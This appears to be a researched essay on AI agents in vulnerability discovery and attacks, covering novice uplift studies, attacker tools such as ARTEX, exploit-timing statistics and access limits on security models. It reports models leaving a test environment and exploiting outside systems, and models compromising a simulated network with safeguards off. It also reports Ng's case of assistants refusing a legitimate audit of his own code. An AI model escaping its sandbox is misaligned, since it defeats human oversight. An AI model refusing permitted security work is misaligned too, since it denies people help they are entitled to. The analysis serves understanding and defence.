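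We can't infer from one success how often beginners succeed, because people who spend six hours and find nothing rarely publish an article about it. Otto's choice of target also improved his chances. More than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities are in plugins, and request forgery is a well-understood mistake with a standard defence. We don't know how long he would have needed with a search engine and a beginner's guide.

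He concludes that for many classes of bugs "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". His case is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the barrier is low for a common type of flaw in software that has many flaws.

Other people who look for flaws in WordPress plugins have had more trouble proving that the flaws are real. A practitioner's post on anchor.host says that AI is very good at spotting code that looks exploitable but much worse at determining whether an attack would get past WordPress's own defences. It attributes most rejected submissions to this weakness. A beginner may be unable to tell which of the model's claims are wrong, and then has to rely on a reviewer such as Patchstack to check them.

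### More finders, and most of them new

Many CVE records name whoever found the flaw. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Finders not credited in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Lbath and colleagues think this suggests that people without an established track record can now find vulnerabilities.

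The number of finders grew partly because the number of records grew. Records that name a finder rose 2.1-fold, while finders rose 2.6-fold, so the average finder had about a fifth fewer records than before. But more records alone would not obviously raise the share of credits going to newcomers.

Missing credits are a bigger problem, because most records name no finder. Judging by the growth figures, the share with a named finder barely changed, from about 46% to 43%, so a general change in crediting can't explain the result. But a few large issuers account for most of the new records. If one of them had only recently begun to name finders, researchers with long careers would look like newcomers.

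The count also treats every newly credited name as a first-time finder, even if the name is a veteran's new handle or belongs to a company or team. Such cases occurred in earlier years too, so they can explain the rise only if they have become more common.

Some of the newcomers must have been credited with several flaws each. About 38,600 of the 2026 records name a finder. If the 70% refers to all the credits in those records, first-timers received at least 27,000 of them. That is an average of at least 2.6 each, even if all 10,326 finders were new. This average fits professionals and companies that have started using agents at least as well as it fits curious amateurs.

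The type of issuer suggests the same thing. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew much faster than those from third parties, which include the issuers that cover WordPress plugins. An amateur like Otto is more likely to go through a third party, although some amateurs report flaws directly to projects. Many of the finders who are new to the catalogue may therefore be experienced engineers who scanned their employer's code.

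The data show that many more people and organisations now find flaws that a CVE issuer accepts, but not how skilled the finders were or whether they used AI. A flaw can also get a CVE record without anyone building an attack that uses it.

### What happens when researchers compare people

Controlled studies can avoid these problems by recruiting people of known skill and giving AI to only some of them. The few that exist mostly used older models or small exercises.

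*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested whether a language model helped 62 Meta employees hack, 31 with experience of attacking systems and 31 technical staff without it. They spent an hour on one hacking exercise with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The study recorded separately whether they identified a possible vulnerability and whether they exploited it. However, everyone used the model in the second hour, so any benefit from practice would look like a benefit from AI. Llama 3 405B is also far weaker than today's agents.

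Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, avoided the practice problem by randomising. They studied reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. They recruited 24 novices, with about two years' experience on average, and 24 experts, with about six. Everyone analysed two small programs, one with a language model and one without, and explained in writing how someone could read a protected file. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8.

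With the model, novices' understanding rate, measured in points per minute, rose by about 98%. There was then no statistically significant difference between them and the experts, who gained little from the model, but with only 24 people in each group, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The size of the novices' gain is also a little uncertain, because the paper gives their rate without the model as 0.04 in one place and apparently as 0.06 in another, compared with 0.07 with it. The 0.06 figure may be an average over both conditions, but if it isn't, the gain was much smaller.

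Results with the model also varied widely around the average. Novices made up five of the ten people who did best with it and nine of the ten who did worst, so having the model was not enough by itself to do well.

The model helped participants understand code more than it helped them judge whether the code was secure. Those who asked it to look for vulnerabilities tended to get lower scores, perhaps partly because people who were stuck were more likely to ask. Three participants spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant code, then reported a nonexistent memory flaw from the model's output.

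Those models, from 2024 and 2025, answered questions about the code but did not explore it themselves. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone, five times each, and compared their scores on seven points with those of the original 48 participants. The table gives the average scores for the people and four of the models.

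| Who analysed the program | First program (of 7) | Second program (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| The middle 28 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| The 10 weakest | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The three strongest models matched the ten best people, though some of those people had probably had a model's help. These models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 47 to 75 minutes for people. The other six models did not consistently match the ten best people. The programs have only about 450 lines each, and the models may have had an advantage because Basque and colleagues had already published the solutions.

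Gemma, one of the weaker models and small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to fetch the code piece by piece and 6.8 when it received all the code at once in a readable form. Preparing the code this way also takes skill, but a well-designed tool can do it for the user.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 24-hour university security contest. The study followed 41 participants who had an AI assistant. Most were undergraduates, and only three counted as experts. The contest had 17 new challenges, in which players exploit a planted weakness to recover a hidden piece of text. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much the assistant helped.

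People with more security knowledge gave the assistant more technical detail and generally did better. Novices often just repeated a question, hoping for a better answer. But some participants with little security knowledge and a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while some with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to at most two such contests before, though nearly all eight had at least moderate security knowledge.

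The contestants' prompts were often the limiting factor. Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best combination of agent software and model scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for $96 of computing. That score would have placed second overall, so a novice might have done better by letting the agent work on its own.

Research in biology supports this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. However, models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them.

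*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one main subject, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who used an AI security tool on five contest challenges and solved four. At least 89% of the other contestants in the comparison also solved three of those four. Because the study followed one main subject, who was already an engineer, it is closer to an anecdote like Otto's story than to an experiment.

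### Do experts gain more?

Many security professionals think expertise matters as much as ever. Guido, whose firm reports large productivity gains from agents, writes that auditors are increasingly judged on whether they knew "where to point the agents and which findings are real". He adds that some people with the right set-up can now outperform others by orders of magnitude. The security company Searchlight Cyber also says the researcher "is not disappearing". Both companies sell expertise, so they have an interest in this view, though they may still be right.

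Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the gain. Suppose a novice who used to find no flaws now finds two a month, while an expert goes from ten to forty. The novice can now do something she couldn't do before, but the expert's increase is fifteen times as large. Basque and colleagues measured something like the novice's gain, and Guido is describing the expert's.

The strongest example on the experts' side comes from Searchlight Cyber. In *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, Kues (2026) reports that he used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and $25 to find a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a site's server. The flaw is in WordPress itself, which Searchlight Cyber says runs a third of the web. Otto spent even less searching the same family of software and found a less serious flaw in one plugin. But Kues is a professional researcher who also had a stronger model, so we can't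 tell how much of the difference came from his expertise. A fair comparison would give Otto the same model and target.

The human studies don't settle how much skill it takes to find a flaw, because they left out the decisions Guido considers important. The researchers chose the targets, and each exercise had a known solution. Contestants didn't need to judge their own work, since recovering the hidden text proved they had succeeded. Experts therefore had little chance to use their knowledge of where to look and which findings matter.

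Expertise seems less necessary for choosing a target than it used to be. A free model gave Otto sensible advice, and OpenAI's models chose their own targets in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Choosing well also matters less when searching is cheap. Carlini and colleagues started a separate run for each file, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects. An expert might have picked the ten most promising, but someone who can pay to scan them all doesn't need to choose. Expertise should matter more when the budget is small or the software is hard to obtain or run.

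The case for expertise is stronger for judging flaws than for finding them. The best agents are usually right that a flaw is real, so a beginner can often rely on them for that. They are worse at judging how serious it is. For example, curl's maintainers reclassified most of one scanner's claimed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. But an outside security expert who didn't know the project's rules might not have done much better, and a beginner can give an agent the project's documents as easily as an expert can.

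Beginners can also leave it to someone else to judge what they find. Otto needed Patchstack to confirm his flaw, and thousands of people like him would each need the same help. Finding a flaw takes less skill than before, but some of the work of judging it has moved to maintainers and bounty programmes, who have little spare time.

An attacker has less need of anyone else's opinion, because running an attack shows whether it works. Agents can build some working exploits without human help. In Anthropic's comparison on browser-engine flaws, which Lbath and colleagues cite, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 14%. Those rates are high enough to be useful to someone who can run many attempts. Most attempts still failed, at least on this demanding kind of target, and an expert might be able to rescue some of the failures where a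 beginner could only try again. How much an expert adds is unknown, because none of the human studies tested this on real software with current agents.

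## Are attackers using the same tools, and with what effect?

Attackers now use AI agents in real intrusions, mostly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and in more places. Public statistics on how soon attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw have barely changed. In tests, the best models can do more than attackers are known to have done with them.

Attackers' tools are built much like an audit harness, but they send agents against running systems that belong to someone else. The agents continue after they find a way in, whereas an audit ends with a report. Several of these tools began as software for authorised security testing.

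### What models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks each contained a weak path for a model to find. Zero Energy had no planted way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

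| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its networks before. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

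The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

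The lack of a security team may matter most, because fifteen hours is a long time to spend inside a monitored network. AISI had noted in an earlier report that its simulated networks didn't penalise models for setting off alerts, so the models had no incentive to avoid detection. Twelve successes on one network also show only that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably compromise that network, and it might do worse on others.

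Still, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed with its safeguards off, so the difference between the models is probably a real gain in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a gain, on challenges that require a model to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. Both did at least as well on the hard challenges as on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

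Labs have also shown models building working exploits from public fixes within hours.

### An early espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage operation in which AI agents did much of the work. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* calls the group behind the operation GTG-1002 and says the agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through the networks and analysed what they found.

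Palo Alto Networks writes that the AI "followed a script" and also that it orchestrated the attack autonomously. These claims are hard to reconcile. If people wrote the script, they had already made some of the important decisions, and the agents were closer to level A2 on the autonomy scale (carrying out steps that a person chose) than to A4. The company also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the AI's autonomy.

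The main evidence for the campaign is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic can see how people use its models, but outsiders can't easily check what it reports. Palo Alto Networks treats the agents' speed and independence as new, but doesn't credit them with discovering a new kind of flaw. The case is therefore better evidence that agents can speed up known work than that they give attackers new flaws to exploit.

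### ARTEX

Most of the incidents reported in late 2026 involve ARTEX, the open-source attack tool in which two security teams found a weakness. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026. In October, after reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and withdrew it, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Copies and a commercial version remain available.

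In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, reporting that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access (control like an administrator's) in under three hours. These were the fastest cases, and the FBI gives no typical time.

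In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup service. According to the FBI's alert, this gave them access to accounts at more than 2,250 further organisations, but Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins in its version of the same summary. Those attempts may have failed, so the weaker claim is safer until the FBI explains the difference.

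It is also unclear how many attackers use ARTEX. The FBI cites researchers who found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. The second figure is a total for almost six months, including panels that may have since disappeared, so it isn't evidence that use grew fivefold in a few weeks. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and neither count would include panels behind firewalls.

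### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four weeks later. *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, describes it as the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission may have caused some of this disruption itself, as its spokesperson said it had temporarily taken down several applications as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly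 and knew of no ransom demand, though the Commission did notify some affected people.

The spokesperson called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. Politico reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified it as ARTEX. The Commission also hasn't said how the attackers got in, so outsiders can't tell whether AI found a new flaw or exploited a known one.

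Other disruptions have even less connection to AI. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the tool to the outages that hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks in mid-November, just as the FBI published its alert. Several of the outages turned out to have technical causes.

### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

Government agencies that have responded to these attacks largely agree that agents increase the attacks' speed and scale. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has dealt with "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, and it names ARTEX and four similar tools. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the tools don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target, but let attackers move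 faster, reach more organisations and try more ways into each one.

The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents work quickly and search exhaustively at low cost, but they are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

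"None of the weaknesses is new" can mean that the type of weakness is familiar or that the particular flaw was already known. Suppose a library has written its own loans page and left out the permission check. Missing checks are a very old kind of mistake, but an agent that finds this one has discovered a flaw nobody had noticed. The NCSC gives a similar example of a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which an agent can find in minutes. Agents do seem to find unnoticed flaws, but mostly of common kinds and in particular organisations' systems. They are not known to be supplying criminals with new flaws in widely used software.

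The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, while the NCSC says the tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. These claims can both be true, because the tools may give beginners abilities that ordinary criminal groups already had, and mainly save such groups time.

In a further warning on 5 December, the FBI describes a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). But according to ThreatRoundup, the FBI also says in this warning that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

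### Cases where AI did find new flaws

The clearest case of agents finding and exploiting new flaws in other people's systems had no human attacker. In the July 2026 incident that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. Lbath and colleagues write that the models found and exploited other previously unknown vulnerabilities in outside systems over days to weeks. Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed this, so the evidence is stronger than for most criminal cases.

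It was also unusual. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer as well. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases, OpenAI's included, the models got in by basic means.

In another case, defenders used AI to find a flaw that attackers later exploited. An agent from the company Hacktron AI discovered the flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. Mascellino reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. Nothing in this account indicates that the attackers used AI. Google, which described the case, calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

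Known attacks therefore fall well short of what the tests suggest is possible, perhaps because attackers don't need to do better. If a cheap agent can find a forgotten key, there is little point in paying for a stronger model to discover a new flaw. Attackers also can't count on access to a leading model with its safeguards off, which AISI had.

### What the attack statistics measure

If agents were helping attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner, the change might appear in public records. Several organisations measure this, and their results seem to conflict:

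| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Median time from CVE record to listing | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| CISA's catalogue | Share listed on or before the day of the CVE record | 24% to 30% each year, with no trend |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flat |
| Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |
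| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.5 in 2025, 18 in January to August 2026 |

The Google figures come from Mascellino and the rest from Lbath and colleagues, who calculated the CISA figures themselves.

Mandiant's estimate of −7 days is the most alarming, because it means attacks began on average a week before the patch. But it is a mean, so a few extreme cases can change it a great deal. Suppose attackers start exploiting nine flaws three days after the patch, and a spy agency starts exploiting a tenth 97 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days and the median is 3 days. Mandiant's result and CISA's stable median could therefore both be right.

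The two measures also start from different events, which don't always fall on the same day. CISA's measure, as Lbath and colleagues use it, starts with the CVE record, and Mandiant's starts with the patch. Most of the decline in Mandiant's figure, from 63 days to 5, came by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that drop.

VulnCheck's measure is closest to the second row of the table. It is the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already exploiting by the day the flaw became public, and like CISA's measure, it shows no trend. But the number of these flaws can rise even when the share is flat. If the share stays at 25% while the total number of exploited flaws rises from 100 to 200, the number exploited by the day they became public rises from 25 to 50.

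Google's figures show a rise in the number of exploited vulnerabilities. They cover both zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix is available, and n-days, which are already public. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and subtracting these from the totals gives a rise from about 2.5 to 7 for n-days. Google suggests that attackers are turning published flaws into attacks more quickly, possibly with AI tools that analyse patches and proofs of concept.

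Much of the rise in zero-days comes from August 2026, which had 22. Without that month, the monthly average for 2026 would be about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level. Attackers also began using ARTEX in August, but agencies say such tools exploit known weaknesses, so there is little reason to connect ARTEX to the rise in zero-days.

The number of exploited flaws rose by about 70%, while the number of disclosed flaws, as counted by CVE records, more than doubled over a similar period. A newly disclosed flaw therefore seems no more likely to be attacked than before, and attackers may simply have had more flaws to choose from.

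Public exploit code is not appearing sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that the first public exploit came a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. These figures are weak evidence about attackers who build exploits privately, since they have no reason to publish them.

### Why the delays might stay the same

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the stable delays. Defenders may have kept up even as findings became more numerous and more serious. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or may use it in ways that the catalogues don't capture. The records can't show which explanation is right.

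Suppose agents let attackers exploit a flaw in one day instead of three, but defenders also use agents and install most patches on the first day. Many of the faster attacks then fail, and the ones that succeed come no earlier on average than if neither side had adopted agents.

Some evidence suggests that defenders have not kept up. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Defenders may have improved since then, but they started from a low level.

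The idea that attackers hardly use AI is less plausible now than it was in the summer. The CISA figures for 2026 cover only flaws whose records appeared by mid-July, though the catalogue can include later attacks on those flaws. The FBI dates the abuse of ARTEX to August at the earliest, and the NCSC dates the marked rise to September. The stable median therefore mostly measures the period before the attacks that worry the agencies.

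Even with newer data, the measure could miss much of what agents change. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be some time after the attack began. If attackers strike on the first day instead of the third, but CISA gets its evidence on the fourth day either way, the recorded delay is the same. A median of 2 to 5 days also leaves little room for the delay to fall. Attackers used the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, which was about average.

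More importantly, all these statistics count flaws, while the agencies describe growth in the number of organisations attacked. That number could double without changing any figure in the table, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against ten organisations or ten thousand. An attack that starts from a forgotten key, or from a mistake in one organisation's own website, usually involves no CVE record.

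Counting attacks directly would be better, but there is little public evidence. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November British officials were pointing to record numbers of patches as a sign of AI's effect, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, because a criminal group that switches to an agent adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks even if it attacks no more organisations than before.

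The NCSC expects incidents to increase, and its chief executive has warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale. One of the agency's senior technical officials argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. These are informed forecasts, not measurements, from an agency that sees incidents the public doesn't.

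Better incident records would help to test claims about attackers' use of AI agents. Few public reports record when an attack began, how the attacker got in and whether an agent was involved. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected. The FBI's December warning names no victims and gives no count. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

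## Who should have access to such tools, and do restrictions work?

An attacker using an agent needs a model, and often an account with the company that runs it. The company can withhold the model, refuse the account or block particular requests. People who write security skills can also choose whether to publish them.

### Four places to set a limit

Suppose two people ask an agent to find flaws in the library program. One maintains the program, and the other wants to steal members' addresses. The code is public, so both can supply the same files and type the same request.

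If the developer shares the model only with chosen partners, a thief can't use it, but a software maintainer probably can't either. Account-based access can distinguish between them if the company checks who users are and what they do. A thief would then have to lie to get access and would leave a record. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI favours this approach, arguing that cyber tools are inherently dual-use, so access should depend on who is using them, how, and what signs of trust are available.

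A limit on requests relies on classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous prompts and answers. The system can then refuse the request or hand it to a weaker model. The limit applies to everyone, including unvetted users. But the two requests about the library program are identical, so a classifier given only the words must allow both or block both.

Keeping a skill private is the weakest of the four limits, because the thief's model can look for missing permission checks without it.

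Companies now combine safeguards with limits on who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos goes to vetted organisations. Claude Opus 5.5, also on general sale, scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic already sells the public a model that is at least as capable, on that test, as one it restricts, and relies on safeguards to keep those abilities from most customers.

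### Who gets the restricted models

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 as a way to limit access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Individual maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

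In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. According to SecurityWeek, later additions focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. Those requirements make sense because an intruder in a partner's systems might be able to use the model as well as steal its findings.

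Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program operates at the account level. It first gave vetted organisations reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for authorised security work. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier includes a Mythos model, and Glasswing's members are moving to the tier called Specialized Access. In six months, access to this class of model expanded from about 50 chosen organisations to any security team that passes the vetting.

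OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and people who prove more about their work can request higher tiers. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a general model modified to have fewer restrictions on security tasks. Companies state their intended use on the application form, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

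Some users benefit from a restricted model without being able to prompt it freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing defensive products. A hospital that buys one can have its systems checked without its staff having to qualify as security researchers.

None of these programmes would have affected Otto, the reporter who found a plugin flaw with two free models. The restrictions apply to the most capable models and the riskiest tasks, so anyone can still do a good deal of ordinary bug-finding.

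### What the limits cost legitimate researchers

The clearest complaint about restrictions comes from Andrew Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had released an open-source agent called OpenWorker. His team tried to check it for flaws using Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Codex mapped out possible lines of attack before refusing to continue. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

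Ng compares this with Hugging Face's experience in July, when the company turned to GLM 5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond to the attack by OpenAI's models. That case is more serious because a company under attack can't wait for someone to approve an application.

Ng writes that he can see no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, but the model can't verify who owns the code. OpenWorker is public, so an attacker could submit the same files and claim to own them. A company could ask users to prove ownership, for instance by making a small change that only the project's maintainers can make. This would have helped Ng's team, but not the many researchers who report flaws in other people's software.

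His account is one case from someone who campaigns for open models, so it doesn't show how often safeguards block legitimate work. He also doesn't mention applying to either company's verification programme. Safeguards may reduce performance only slightly outside security. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

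Vetted users face other drawbacks. By default, Anthropic keeps what they send to a Mythos model for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A firm like Synacktiv, which promises that clients' code never leaves its own systems, couldn't accept that. Anthropic plans to offer monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some customers who already had no-retention agreements can keep them.

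Access can also disappear without warning. DataFunTalk's *Testing GLM‑5.2* reports that in June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign citizens' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reportedly covered users abroad and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable and later restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved. A security team that had built its audits around the model would have had to stop them or switch models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, which helps defenders but is also the main worry about attackers using one.

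### Should security skills be public?

Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Atlassian have all published skills. One argument for publishing them is that outsiders can find mistakes in a public skill, including dangerous instructions. Another is that a small team can use methods it doesn't have the resources to develop. The methods are also mostly old, such as looking for variants of known flaws, which security researchers did long before anyone wrote the technique down for an agent.

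The public argument is mostly about models, but much of it also applies to skills. Ng argues that open models and open agent software lead to safer systems. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, says open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, who calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

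The case for caution with skills is that they package expertise so that people can use it with little study. Someone who reads an auditing textbook still has to learn the method, whereas an agent can follow a skill immediately. Skills are also free to copy, and the author can't recall the copies. ARTEX, for example, still circulates even though its developer withdrew it.

A skill also can't check that its user has permission. Rules like Cloudflare's against touching live systems help an honest user avoid accidents, but they are text in a file on the user's own computer, and the agent has only the user's word that an audit is authorised. Saying that a skill is for defence states the author's intent but doesn't enforce it. Enforcement has to come from the sandbox, the account or the model's safeguards. Fable 5.2's safeguards still apply when someone uses a public skill with it, but a downloaded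 model may have none.

Security researchers have long argued over whether to release tools that attackers could also use. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses, and critics feared a wave of break-ins that never came. In 2003 H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that both testers and criminals came to use. Bruce Schneier defended research into flaws, saying it teaches people to think like attackers. Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, replied that years of such research had not made software any better.

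Restricting access to a tool has not always worked. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, screened their customers, but criminals used pirated copies for years. In 2023 Microsoft and Cobalt Strike's owner went to court to disrupt the use of those copies.

These precedents don't settle what to do about skills, which are much less powerful on their own than Metasploit. In the smart-contract test, the choice of model mattered far more than access to public skills, so publishing a typical audit skill seems to carry a small risk and probably a small benefit.

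The content of the published material matters more. A skill that stops at the smallest proof of a flaw helps an attacker less than a framework like ARTEX, which goes on to break into someone else's network. Skills for writing patches mainly help defenders. Some knowledge is better kept private because publishing it would put other people at risk. For example, Atlassian's unreleased rules about flaws in its own products would help anyone attacking its customers.

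### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a model keeps an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Several groups have estimated how long that takes by comparing open-weight models with the closed models that reached the same scores earlier:

| Who measured | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024, on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
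| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

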